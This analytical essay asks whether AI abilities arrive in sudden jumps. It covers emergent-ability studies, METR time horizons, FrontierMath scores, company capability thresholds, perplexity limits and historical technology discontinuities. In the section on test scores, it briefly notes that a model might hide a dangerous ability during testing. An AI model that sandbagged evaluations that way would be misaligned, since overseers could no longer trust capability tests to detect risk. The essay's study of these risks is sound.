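Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which ability seemed to jump. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Training with ten or a hundred times as much computing made almost no difference until the version with 13 billion parameters, which did much better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, and models of 70 to 280 billion did far better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

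Researchers can write off an ability too early. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the design was at fault. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, and it scored well above chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the scoring. An arithmetic test usually gives a point only if every digit is right, so the score follows the p^n curve for long tasks. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 60 to 90 percent, its chance of getting all five digits of an answer right rises from 8 to 59 percent, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2 to 0.5. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. A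 model that assigns a 24 percent probability to the right option and 25 percent to a wrong one scores nothing, but a small shift in those probabilities earns full marks.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities arrive suddenly in GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump in performance between smaller and larger models became a steady improvement, though the models' answers were the same. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the small models were above chance. A model that solves one problem in 300 will score zero on a 100-question test about 72 percent of the time, so a short test can miss a weak ability.

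They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those rules, since commonly used rules will produce many of the jumps whatever the cause. As a more direct check, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

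Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, they found that loss was already improving in models whose accuracy was still at chance. But they doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, and later results support them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) repeats the Brier-score test on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, using models saved at many points in training. Performance still stays flat until loss drops below a certain level, and then rises sharply.

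Some tasks do require a minimum model size. A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text in a fixed number of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve if it has too few layers. Changing how answers are scored can't remove that limit. But the problem is artificial, and the result doesn't establish that any of the jumps in the 2022 collection had the same cause.

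### Training the same model many times

Both sides of this argument mostly looked at graphs with one model at each size. But training involves chance, because developers start a model from random numbers and feed it text in a random order. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained hundreds of small transformers at each of several sizes, varying only those random choices within each size.

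The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers, which requires a general method of addition. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one for models that had the method and one for models that didn't. As the models got bigger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of models that succeeded and the average score both rose gradually.

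Suppose that 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of training runs succeed at five increasing model sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size will probably see a jump somewhere, but where it appears depends partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues found that some random starts produced a sudden jump and others an almost straight line, on the same task with the same training data.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marks with a continuous measure, the worst loss on any token in the answer. They did find one abrupt change in the distribution itself. No model with fewer than three layers learned the general method, but some with three layers did. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained only one model per size would have put the threshold in the wrong place.

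Repeating this with a large language model would be too expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead took a trained model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, replaced its last layer with random numbers, and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They made 80 copies for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10 percent, the copies split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. When the share of questions was above 20 percent, all 80 copies scored about 25 percent or higher. A model three times the size showed no such split at 10 percent. The ability that arrived suddenly was mainly answering in multiple-choice format, which is very different from a dangerous skill. The copies also shared nearly all of their original training.

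In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when it gains an ability. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts each. One task was to continue a repeated string of digits. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do it, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between random starts.

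In a given run, the probability that the model gave to the right digit stayed tiny and then rose sharply between two saved copies. Some of its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on for its next prediction, changed at the same time. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly, and afterwards they focused on the previous digit and the place where the string had occurred before. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it. This alone recovered most of the missing performance.

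This is good evidence of a mechanism, at least for simple skills in small models. It also explains why partial progress can be invisible, because a model needs several heads to learn complementary patterns, and having only half of them helps little. But GPT-3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, and nobody knows whether an ability such as planning a cyberattack depends on a few attention patterns or on thousands of separate skills whose gains would average out into smooth progress.

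So Schaeffer and colleagues were right that the way abilities are scored creates many of the jumps and that a better measure can reveal progress underneath, but some jumps are real, as Wei and colleagues claimed. Neither group had allowed for chance differences between training runs, which matter for safety. If one training run in ten at some size produces a dangerous ability, a company that tests its own model has a 90 percent chance of not finding it. If ten companies each train a model of that size, the chance that at least one of the models has the ability is 65 percent.

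### METR's task lengths

METR's measure of task length combines results from hundreds of tasks into one number, so it is better for showing a general trend than for detecting a single new ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster.

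The horizon has risen from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. On a logarithmic scale these points lie near a straight line, which is what exponential growth looks like. How steep the line is depends on where it starts. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, it calculated three doubling times:

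| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |

METR chose an exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because progress had not slowed. But doubling times get shorter towards the present, as they would on a faster-than-exponential curve, and the comparison ended before most of the recent models came out. METR says the new tasks may explain part of the change, since the larger set lowered its estimates for old models and raised them for new ones.

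A change of slope isn't a discontinuity, though, and the measurements are too noisy to show whether a discontinuity has occurred. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came out about 75 days later. Its expected horizon was about 8 hours if horizons double every 131 days, or about 9.6 hours if they double every 89. METR estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which includes both of those figures. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. Since May 2026 METR has warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. It also had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

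METR's trend in time horizons has held up better than its estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, including the attempts at which they failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all the tasks alike shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR gave harder tasks to better experts, because the long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest.

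Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a modest improvement, but needs a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If so, a sudden tenfold rise in the lower range would be little evidence of a jump in ability. The finding also suggests that the recent acceleration is real, and perhaps bigger than it looks on the graph, because AI went through the harder range faster than the easier one.

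Whether progress looks sudden also depends on which models are plotted. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic gave METR access to results from unreleased models, and that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the public models alone could support a case for a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding the unreleased models turns the apparent step into a steeper slope, so outsiders may see a jump where the company saw a series of smaller improvements.

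A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes on individual tasks. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its results were all or nothing on most tasks near its limit. The trend is smooth because models become able to do different tasks at different times, much as a thousand companies with different weak points become vulnerable one by one.

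### How much carries over to real work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. They graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, and when METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

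That last result offers little reassurance. "Useful or not" is an all-or-nothing score, so steadily improving designs would all fail it until some became good enough to be useful. A rating of how much work each design still needed would be more informative.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research without help in March, and 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

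Naam is right about the level of performance. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks came out in February, and eight months later OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs. But doubling a success rate in seven months is fast progress. These figures are evidence that performance on real work lags behind the benchmark, but they don't show whether it will later follow the same kind of curve.

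### From 5 to 97.6 percent in fourteen months

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best AI score was about 5 percent when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

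Steady progress would also produce this pattern, even though it looks like a threshold effect. We can check this using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 5 percent the log-odds are ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95), or −2.94, and at 97.6 percent they are 3.71. That is a rise of 6.65 over 14 months, or about 0.47 a month. A model family that improved at exactly that rate would have scored about 18 percent in October 2025, 48 percent in January 2026, 79 percent in April and 94 percent in July. Its score would never have risen by more than about 12 points in a month.

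In Elo terms that is about 83 points a month, whereas chess engines gained about 50 a year, so steady progress can be extremely fast. Performance on OpenAI's internal research tasks improved by 0.15 to 0.18 a month on the original scale, at most a little over a third as fast.

The calculation shows only that a jump isn't needed to explain the two scores. Any two points fit a straight line, and a sudden leap in August 2026 would have given the same two scores. Distinguishing steady growth from a leap would require intermediate scores on the same problems, since the revision also makes the first and last scores less comparable. Log-odds are also imprecise near the top of the scale, because on a test of a few dozen problems one more or one fewer correct answer changes them a lot.

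Open problems in mathematics make the change look even more abrupt. Nobody has solved these problems, so AI starts with a score of zero, and partial progress rarely counts. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each of a thousand problems, it would be expected to solve one. If its log-odds then rose at the FrontierMath rate, the expected number solved would be only about 11 after five months, but 100 after ten and 550 after fifteen.

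Something like this happened in mathematics in the autumn of 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate hard optimization tasks. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that Aaronson reacted to the series of results by repeating an obscenity four times in capitals. It also reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

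Nobody has measured AI's chance of solving research problems month by month, so the thousand-problem calculation shows only that gradual gains could have had this effect, not that they did. Either way, the effect on the field was abrupt. This matters for the debate about risk because the people who have to respond to AI, such as mathematicians and network defenders, experience the results and not the log-odds. Anyone who waited for a famous theorem would have had almost no warning, although tracking Tier 4 scores in early 2026 would have given them some.

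Forecasters who track such curves can still underestimate progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* extrapolated METR's trend and guessed that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, most likely between 15 and 40. By February 2026, the estimate was already 12 hours.

### Where companies draw the line

AI companies mostly manage these risks with capability thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model counts as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model,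 and during development for a Critical one.

Sudden abilities make these lines harder to use, even if danger doesn't jump at them, because a company tests one model and then trains another, which may cross the line before the next test. If a company tests a new model every four months, METR's time horizon will nearly double between tests at the pace since 2023, and grow 2.6-fold at the pace since 2024. A safety margin therefore has to cover at least that much ordinary progress, plus some chance variation in training.

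Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) object in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that capability thresholds do not specify how much risk is acceptable. Other industries specify this directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may increase the chance that criminals do a given amount of damage.

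A limit on the probability of harm takes into account how capable the model is, who has access to it, and how good the safeguards are. If the limit is set in advance, a company can't declare a risk acceptable after the fact just because the model is ready to ship. But the probability is hard to estimate. Suppose a regulator accepts a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that someone uses AI to release a pathogen, and 20 groups a year would try. Each group's chance of success could then be no more than about one in 200,000. No test of an AI model can measure a probability that small, and nobody knows whether the number of groups is 20 or 2.

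Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) make much the same objection in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that for rare or novel catastrophes, risk estimates may give a very broad plausible range when a regulator needs a specific cutoff. Koessler and colleagues largely accept this. They propose a compromise in which companies decide how much risk they will tolerate, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then make day-to-day decisions by testing for those capabilities. This would at least let outsiders see which step of the reasoning they disagree with.

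AI companies have mostly not defined how much risk they would tolerate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

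It is hard to tell when a vaguely defined threshold has been crossed. After METR's November report on Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra of METR judged that the company had already passed its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. In an amended securities filing that month, Anthropic agreed that the threshold was met, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

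### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity is a smoother measure that might work better. It is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how the perplexity of its models had improved, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using perplexity to pace AI development. On November 30, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on perplexity-based limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

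There is a decent case for limiting AI models by their perplexity. Perplexity improves predictably, doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions, and doesn't saturate the way FrontierMath did. The 2024 work on loss also supports such a limit, because if abilities tend to appear at particular levels of loss, a limit on loss would hold back the abilities that appear only at lower levels.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks instead of by predicting text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) supports part of his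 argument. It notes that training after the prediction stage can substantially change performance on tasks even when the computing used for the prediction stage stays the same. Companies could therefore still improve their models through later training under a cap on perplexity.

Averaging loss over all tokens can also hide a large gain in a dangerous ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on knowing how to make a pathogen, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.5. The probability it gives to the right token rises from under 1 percent to about 60 percent. But its average loss falls by only 0.00045, which lowers a perplexity of 7 to 6.997, a change that a regulator tracking perplexity would not notice.

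So perplexity could help slow AI development overall, which is what Altman and Brockman had in mind, but it could be nearly useless for judging whether a particular model is dangerous. Even its use for slowing development is limited, because nobody can predict which level of loss goes with which ability. Companies could find out only by training and testing models, and by then a model with the new ability would already exist.

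### What a test score leaves out

Even a perfect capability test would not directly measure harm. METR reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, because measuring 99 percent reliability would take many more tasks. An employer may need 99 percent reliability, but a criminal who can retry without consequence needs much less. A model with a 5 percent chance of completing an attack would fail all six of METR's attempts about 74 percent of the time. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

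A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. The software that gives a model tools and keeps it on task affects what the model can do. When METR switched from one such system to another, its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. An attacker may build better software than the testers did. Stelling and colleagues also mention that a model might hide a dangerous ability during testing. But a high score doesn't show whether anybody will use the ability, or whether defenders have the same tool.

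Some harms barely depend on a model's capability. Raman and colleagues count large-scale discrimination and the erosion of trust by misinformation among the risks that could become intolerable. A mediocre model that helps screen half the job applicants in a country can cause more discrimination than a highly capable one with a thousand users, even if it is nowhere near any capability threshold.

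## How often earlier technologies jumped

METR's measurements cover only models released since 2019, which is too short a period to show how often a technology jumps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts, the group that studied chess ratings, spent several years collecting much longer records, such as those for ships, buildings and explosives, to estimate how likely a jump in AI is.

### Measuring a jump in years

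AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of the fastest message across the Atlantic. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend the progress came. For example, if a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. Jumps of at least 100 years count as large. AI Impacts called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it.

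Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
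| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one such jump. On average, a trend jumped about once every thousand years, but these jumps made up 14 percent of its progress.

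The size of a jump depends on which curve researchers extend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and came about 400 years earlier than exponential growth would have predicted. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the growth of British warships had been closer to hyperbolic. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

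Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes it very hard for any AI advance to qualify. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, ten years of progress is almost 28 doublings. A ten-year jump from a horizon of 12 hours would produce a model that could do a task that would take one person more than a million years of working time. A two-year jump would take the horizon from 12 hours to about 14 working weeks. An overnight jump of that size would alarm nearly everyone, but AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years. So the lack of jumps in the study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, is only weak evidence of smoothness. AlexNet, the neural network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years old.

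### How the cases were found

AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions of jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. It warns that this probably skewed the sample heavily towards large jumps, so 32 percent is best read as a rough upper limit for technological trends in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, supports a lower figure, with 12 "big" jumps among 50 technologies. If a third of those jumps would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the survey's author assumes, the share is 8 percent.

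The search also turned up famous inventions that apparently mattered a great deal without departing far from the earlier trend. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, because the steepest fall began slightly before doctors could have used it widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin put cotton processing perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend, though the data are very poor.

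Some kinds of measure jump much more often than others. Grace separates the features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to what people want from it. Product features had 4.6 jumps per trend, counting the less certain ones, and all other measures had 0.7. This is likely because people work constantly on what they care about most, which leaves fewer large gains to find at once.

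By that reasoning, the general usefulness of AI should improve fairly smoothly, since companies spend billions of dollars on it. But few companies try to make a model better at designing pathogens. Any improvement in that skill would be a by-product of training for something else, much as the extreme altitude of the German army's shells was a by-product of its wish to hit Paris from 75 miles away. Dangerous skills may therefore be more prone to jumps.

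### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a safety plan that relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities won't jump ahead of the computing, data and research effort that go into them. If that is right, the company can test its safeguards on each model and extrapolate the results to the next, without having to prepare for arbitrarily powerful systems.

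The assumption doesn't rule out sudden change in calendar time. If AI takes over AI research, research effort could multiply within months, and capability with it. Shah and colleagues would still call this continuous, because capability kept pace with research effort. They also expect AI to do much of the safety work by then, which would speed up safety research.

Shah and colleagues start from the base rate. When thousands of researchers work on a problem, they argue, it splits into many smaller ones. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the smaller problems are alternative routes to the same goal, their separate gains average out. Either way, overall progress should be smooth, and they cite the AI Impacts research as confirmation that large jumps are rare. But after finishing the expanded study, Grace thought large jumps were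 more common than she had before, "though still not that common".

The evidence from AI so far mostly points to gradual improvement. Owen predicted scores on two broad tests to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computing. Gadre and colleagues predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring more than 90 percent, and the two they describe both involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing. However, smoother scoring may be a product of hindsight, since researchers tend to look for a smooth measure only after the natural one has jumped.

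An error of 20 points is small when a safety plan requires only a rough idea of the next model's performance, but large when a company has set a threshold at 50 percent, because a model it expects to score 40 percent could score 60.

Shah and colleagues then consider reasons future AI might differ, and find threshold effects the most convincing. For example, models might gain many new abilities at once when their reasoning becomes coherent enough. The researchers discount this argument because other fields also have thresholds but rarely see jumps, and conclude that "the impact of crossing thresholds is likely to be minimal".

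This step is weaker than the rest because it judges trends that have a threshold by how often all trends jump. Suppose 10 trends in 100 have a threshold, and 6 of those jump, along with 2 of the other 90. Only 8 percent of all trends jump, but 60 percent of those with a threshold do. The relevant figure is how often a technology crosses a threshold without jumping, and nobody has counted that.

Some of AI Impacts' ten events involved thresholds. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, when the Wright brothers' machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners a few years later. But aeroplanes could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they reached a threshold in range, about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to make the crossing non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record for crossing speed therefore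 jumped in a single day, although aeroplanes had been getting faster gradually for sixteen years.

Shah and colleagues' conclusion also concerns general capability, and evidence that capability rarely jumps doesn't show that harm rarely jumps. They partly address this by arguing that a sudden gain in one skill will usually leave other skills as bottlenecks to doing anything serious. But if the skill that improves was the last bottleneck, a narrow gain is enough to complete an attack. AI Impacts mostly measured what technologies could do, so its study contains almost no information about how often harm jumps.

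### The atomic bomb

In about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the size of this jump to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy. People usually credit the chain reaction, which fizzles below a critical mass, but that threshold instead explains why nobody could work up to the first atomic bomb by building one with less than the critical mass.

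The cost of explosive power didn't fall suddenly when nuclear weapons arrived. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates about $10,500 for a ton of TNT and $16,800 for the same energy from an early atomic bomb, or $111,000 including a share of the Manhattan Project's costs. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the bomb casing, but nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper at first. An American plan from 2013 works out at about $400 for the same energy, so the large savings came later.

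The atomic bomb increased destruction less than it increased explosive energy. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated in 1946 that it would have taken 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs to match the damage at Hiroshima. The atomic bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT, but much of that went into the city centre, which received many times more than was needed to flatten it. However, dropping 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs would have required 220 B-29 bombers, while the atomic bomb required one.

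Depending on the estimate, the first atomic attack, on Hiroshima, killed somewhat fewer people than the earlier firebombing of Tokyo or up to twice as many. On the night of 9 March 1945, more than 330 B-29s burned a large part of Tokyo. *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2014) puts the dead at between 80,000 and somewhat over 100,000 in Tokyo, and at between 90,000 and 160,000 in Hiroshima. The Survey counted fewer at Hiroshima, 60,000 to 70,000.

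Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, argues that firebombing and atomic bombing differ in deadliness even when their death tolls are equal. The Tokyo raid killed at most 7 percent of the people in the targeted areas, while the atomic bomb killed 26 to 46 percent of the people in Hiroshima, a much smaller city. He estimates that the same bomb on central Tokyo would have killed between 213,000 and 381,000 people, two to four times the toll of the firebombing, depending on the aiming point and on uncertain population figures. The bomb had more than two thousand times the energy per kilogram of any earlier explosive.

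Tokyo is also an unusually deadly raid to use as a comparison. Later fire raids killed far fewer people, partly because residents could hear hundreds of bombers coming and flee. The Survey records that one attack destroyed 47 percent of Yokohama, a city of 900,000, in less than an hour, and killed fewer than 5,000 people. By the Survey's figures, someone in Hiroshima was more than 40 times as likely to die as someone in Yokohama. The all-clear had sounded in Hiroshima because so few planes were in the sky. Much of the jump in harm therefore came from surprise, which kept people from fleeing as they had in the fire raids.

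Nuclear weapons took about two decades to become a threat to civilisation. By the end of its 1946 tests, the United States had built nine atomic bombs and exploded five. The nine had a combined yield of about 180 kilotons, half the maximum of a single B61-7, a later American bomb. Hydrogen bombs followed in the 1950s, and by the mid-1960s the country had more than 30,000 warheads. Energy per kilogram, by contrast, jumped by about 7,000 years' worth of earlier progress with the first atomic bombs. The bomb also raised the deaths from a single raid, but by how much depends heavily on the comparison.

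Those two decades gave governments some time to respond, but the delay came from the time factories needed to make enough uranium and plutonium. One side of a debate under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* holds that people who credit the bomb's suddenness entirely to physics forget this. A trained AI model is a file that can be copied in minutes. Running many copies still requires chips and electricity, so AI also has a production delay, though probably a shorter one.

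Deaths are also a poor measure of nuclear risk after 1945. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since then, yet 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* discusses estimates of a 20 or even 50 percent chance of a nuclear conflict of some size this century. If those estimates are roughly right, the risk rose greatly while the yearly death toll from nuclear attacks stayed at zero.

### Horses

Engines improved gradually, but the harm to horses still came fairly quickly. Steam engines had been improving since about 1700, and for two centuries they did horses no visible damage. The number of horses on American farms rose from 10.4 million in 1880 to 19.8 million in 1910, during the railway age. Anyone judging engines by that record would have underestimated the danger to horses.

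Compared with 1920, the number of horses and mules on American farms was down 44 percent by 1940, about 70 percent by 1950, and about 87 percent by 1958. This decline was slower than in the common account, in which 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The steepest part came late. USDA's *Horses and Mules* gives 11.6 million animals in 1945 and 4.1 million in 1954, a loss of nearly two thirds.

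Horses are an example of a long safe record followed by a rapid decline, but not of a jump. Each farmer had a threshold, the point at which a tractor became cheaper than a team, and these thresholds varied with farm size, crop and fuel price. Horse counts already showed the direction of the trend by 1930. The average rate of decline rose from about 3 percent a year before 1940 to 6 percent in the 1940s and 10 percent in the 1950s.

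The replacement of horses is a better precedent for job losses than for catastrophe. Farmers decided how many horses to breed, and the horses had no other work and no say. People own the machines that might replace them and can vote on what to do about it. The comparison becomes more worrying only if AI systems, or a few people who control them, start making those decisions instead.

### Humans and chimpanzees

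*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's reading of the gap between human and chimpanzee intelligence as a threshold effect, and attributes it to a change in what evolution selected for. It argues that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and favoured intelligence only occasionally, when it helped in social competition. Intelligence grew quickly while that pressure lasted. AI companies have been aiming for intelligence all along, so on this account they should pass through the intermediate stages.

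This is a good objection to expecting a jump in the abilities companies train for. It is less convincing for abilities they don't measure, which could improve incidentally, as intelligence did in apes. It also doesn't explain why a modest change in the brain had such large effects.

Human intelligence took a long time to transform the world. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and reached the moon in 1969. For nearly all of that time they had the necessary brains but not the metallurgy, mathematics or institutions. As with nuclear weapons, the new ability had to build up before it could have such large effects. AI may not need as long, because its training data already contains much of what people accumulated.

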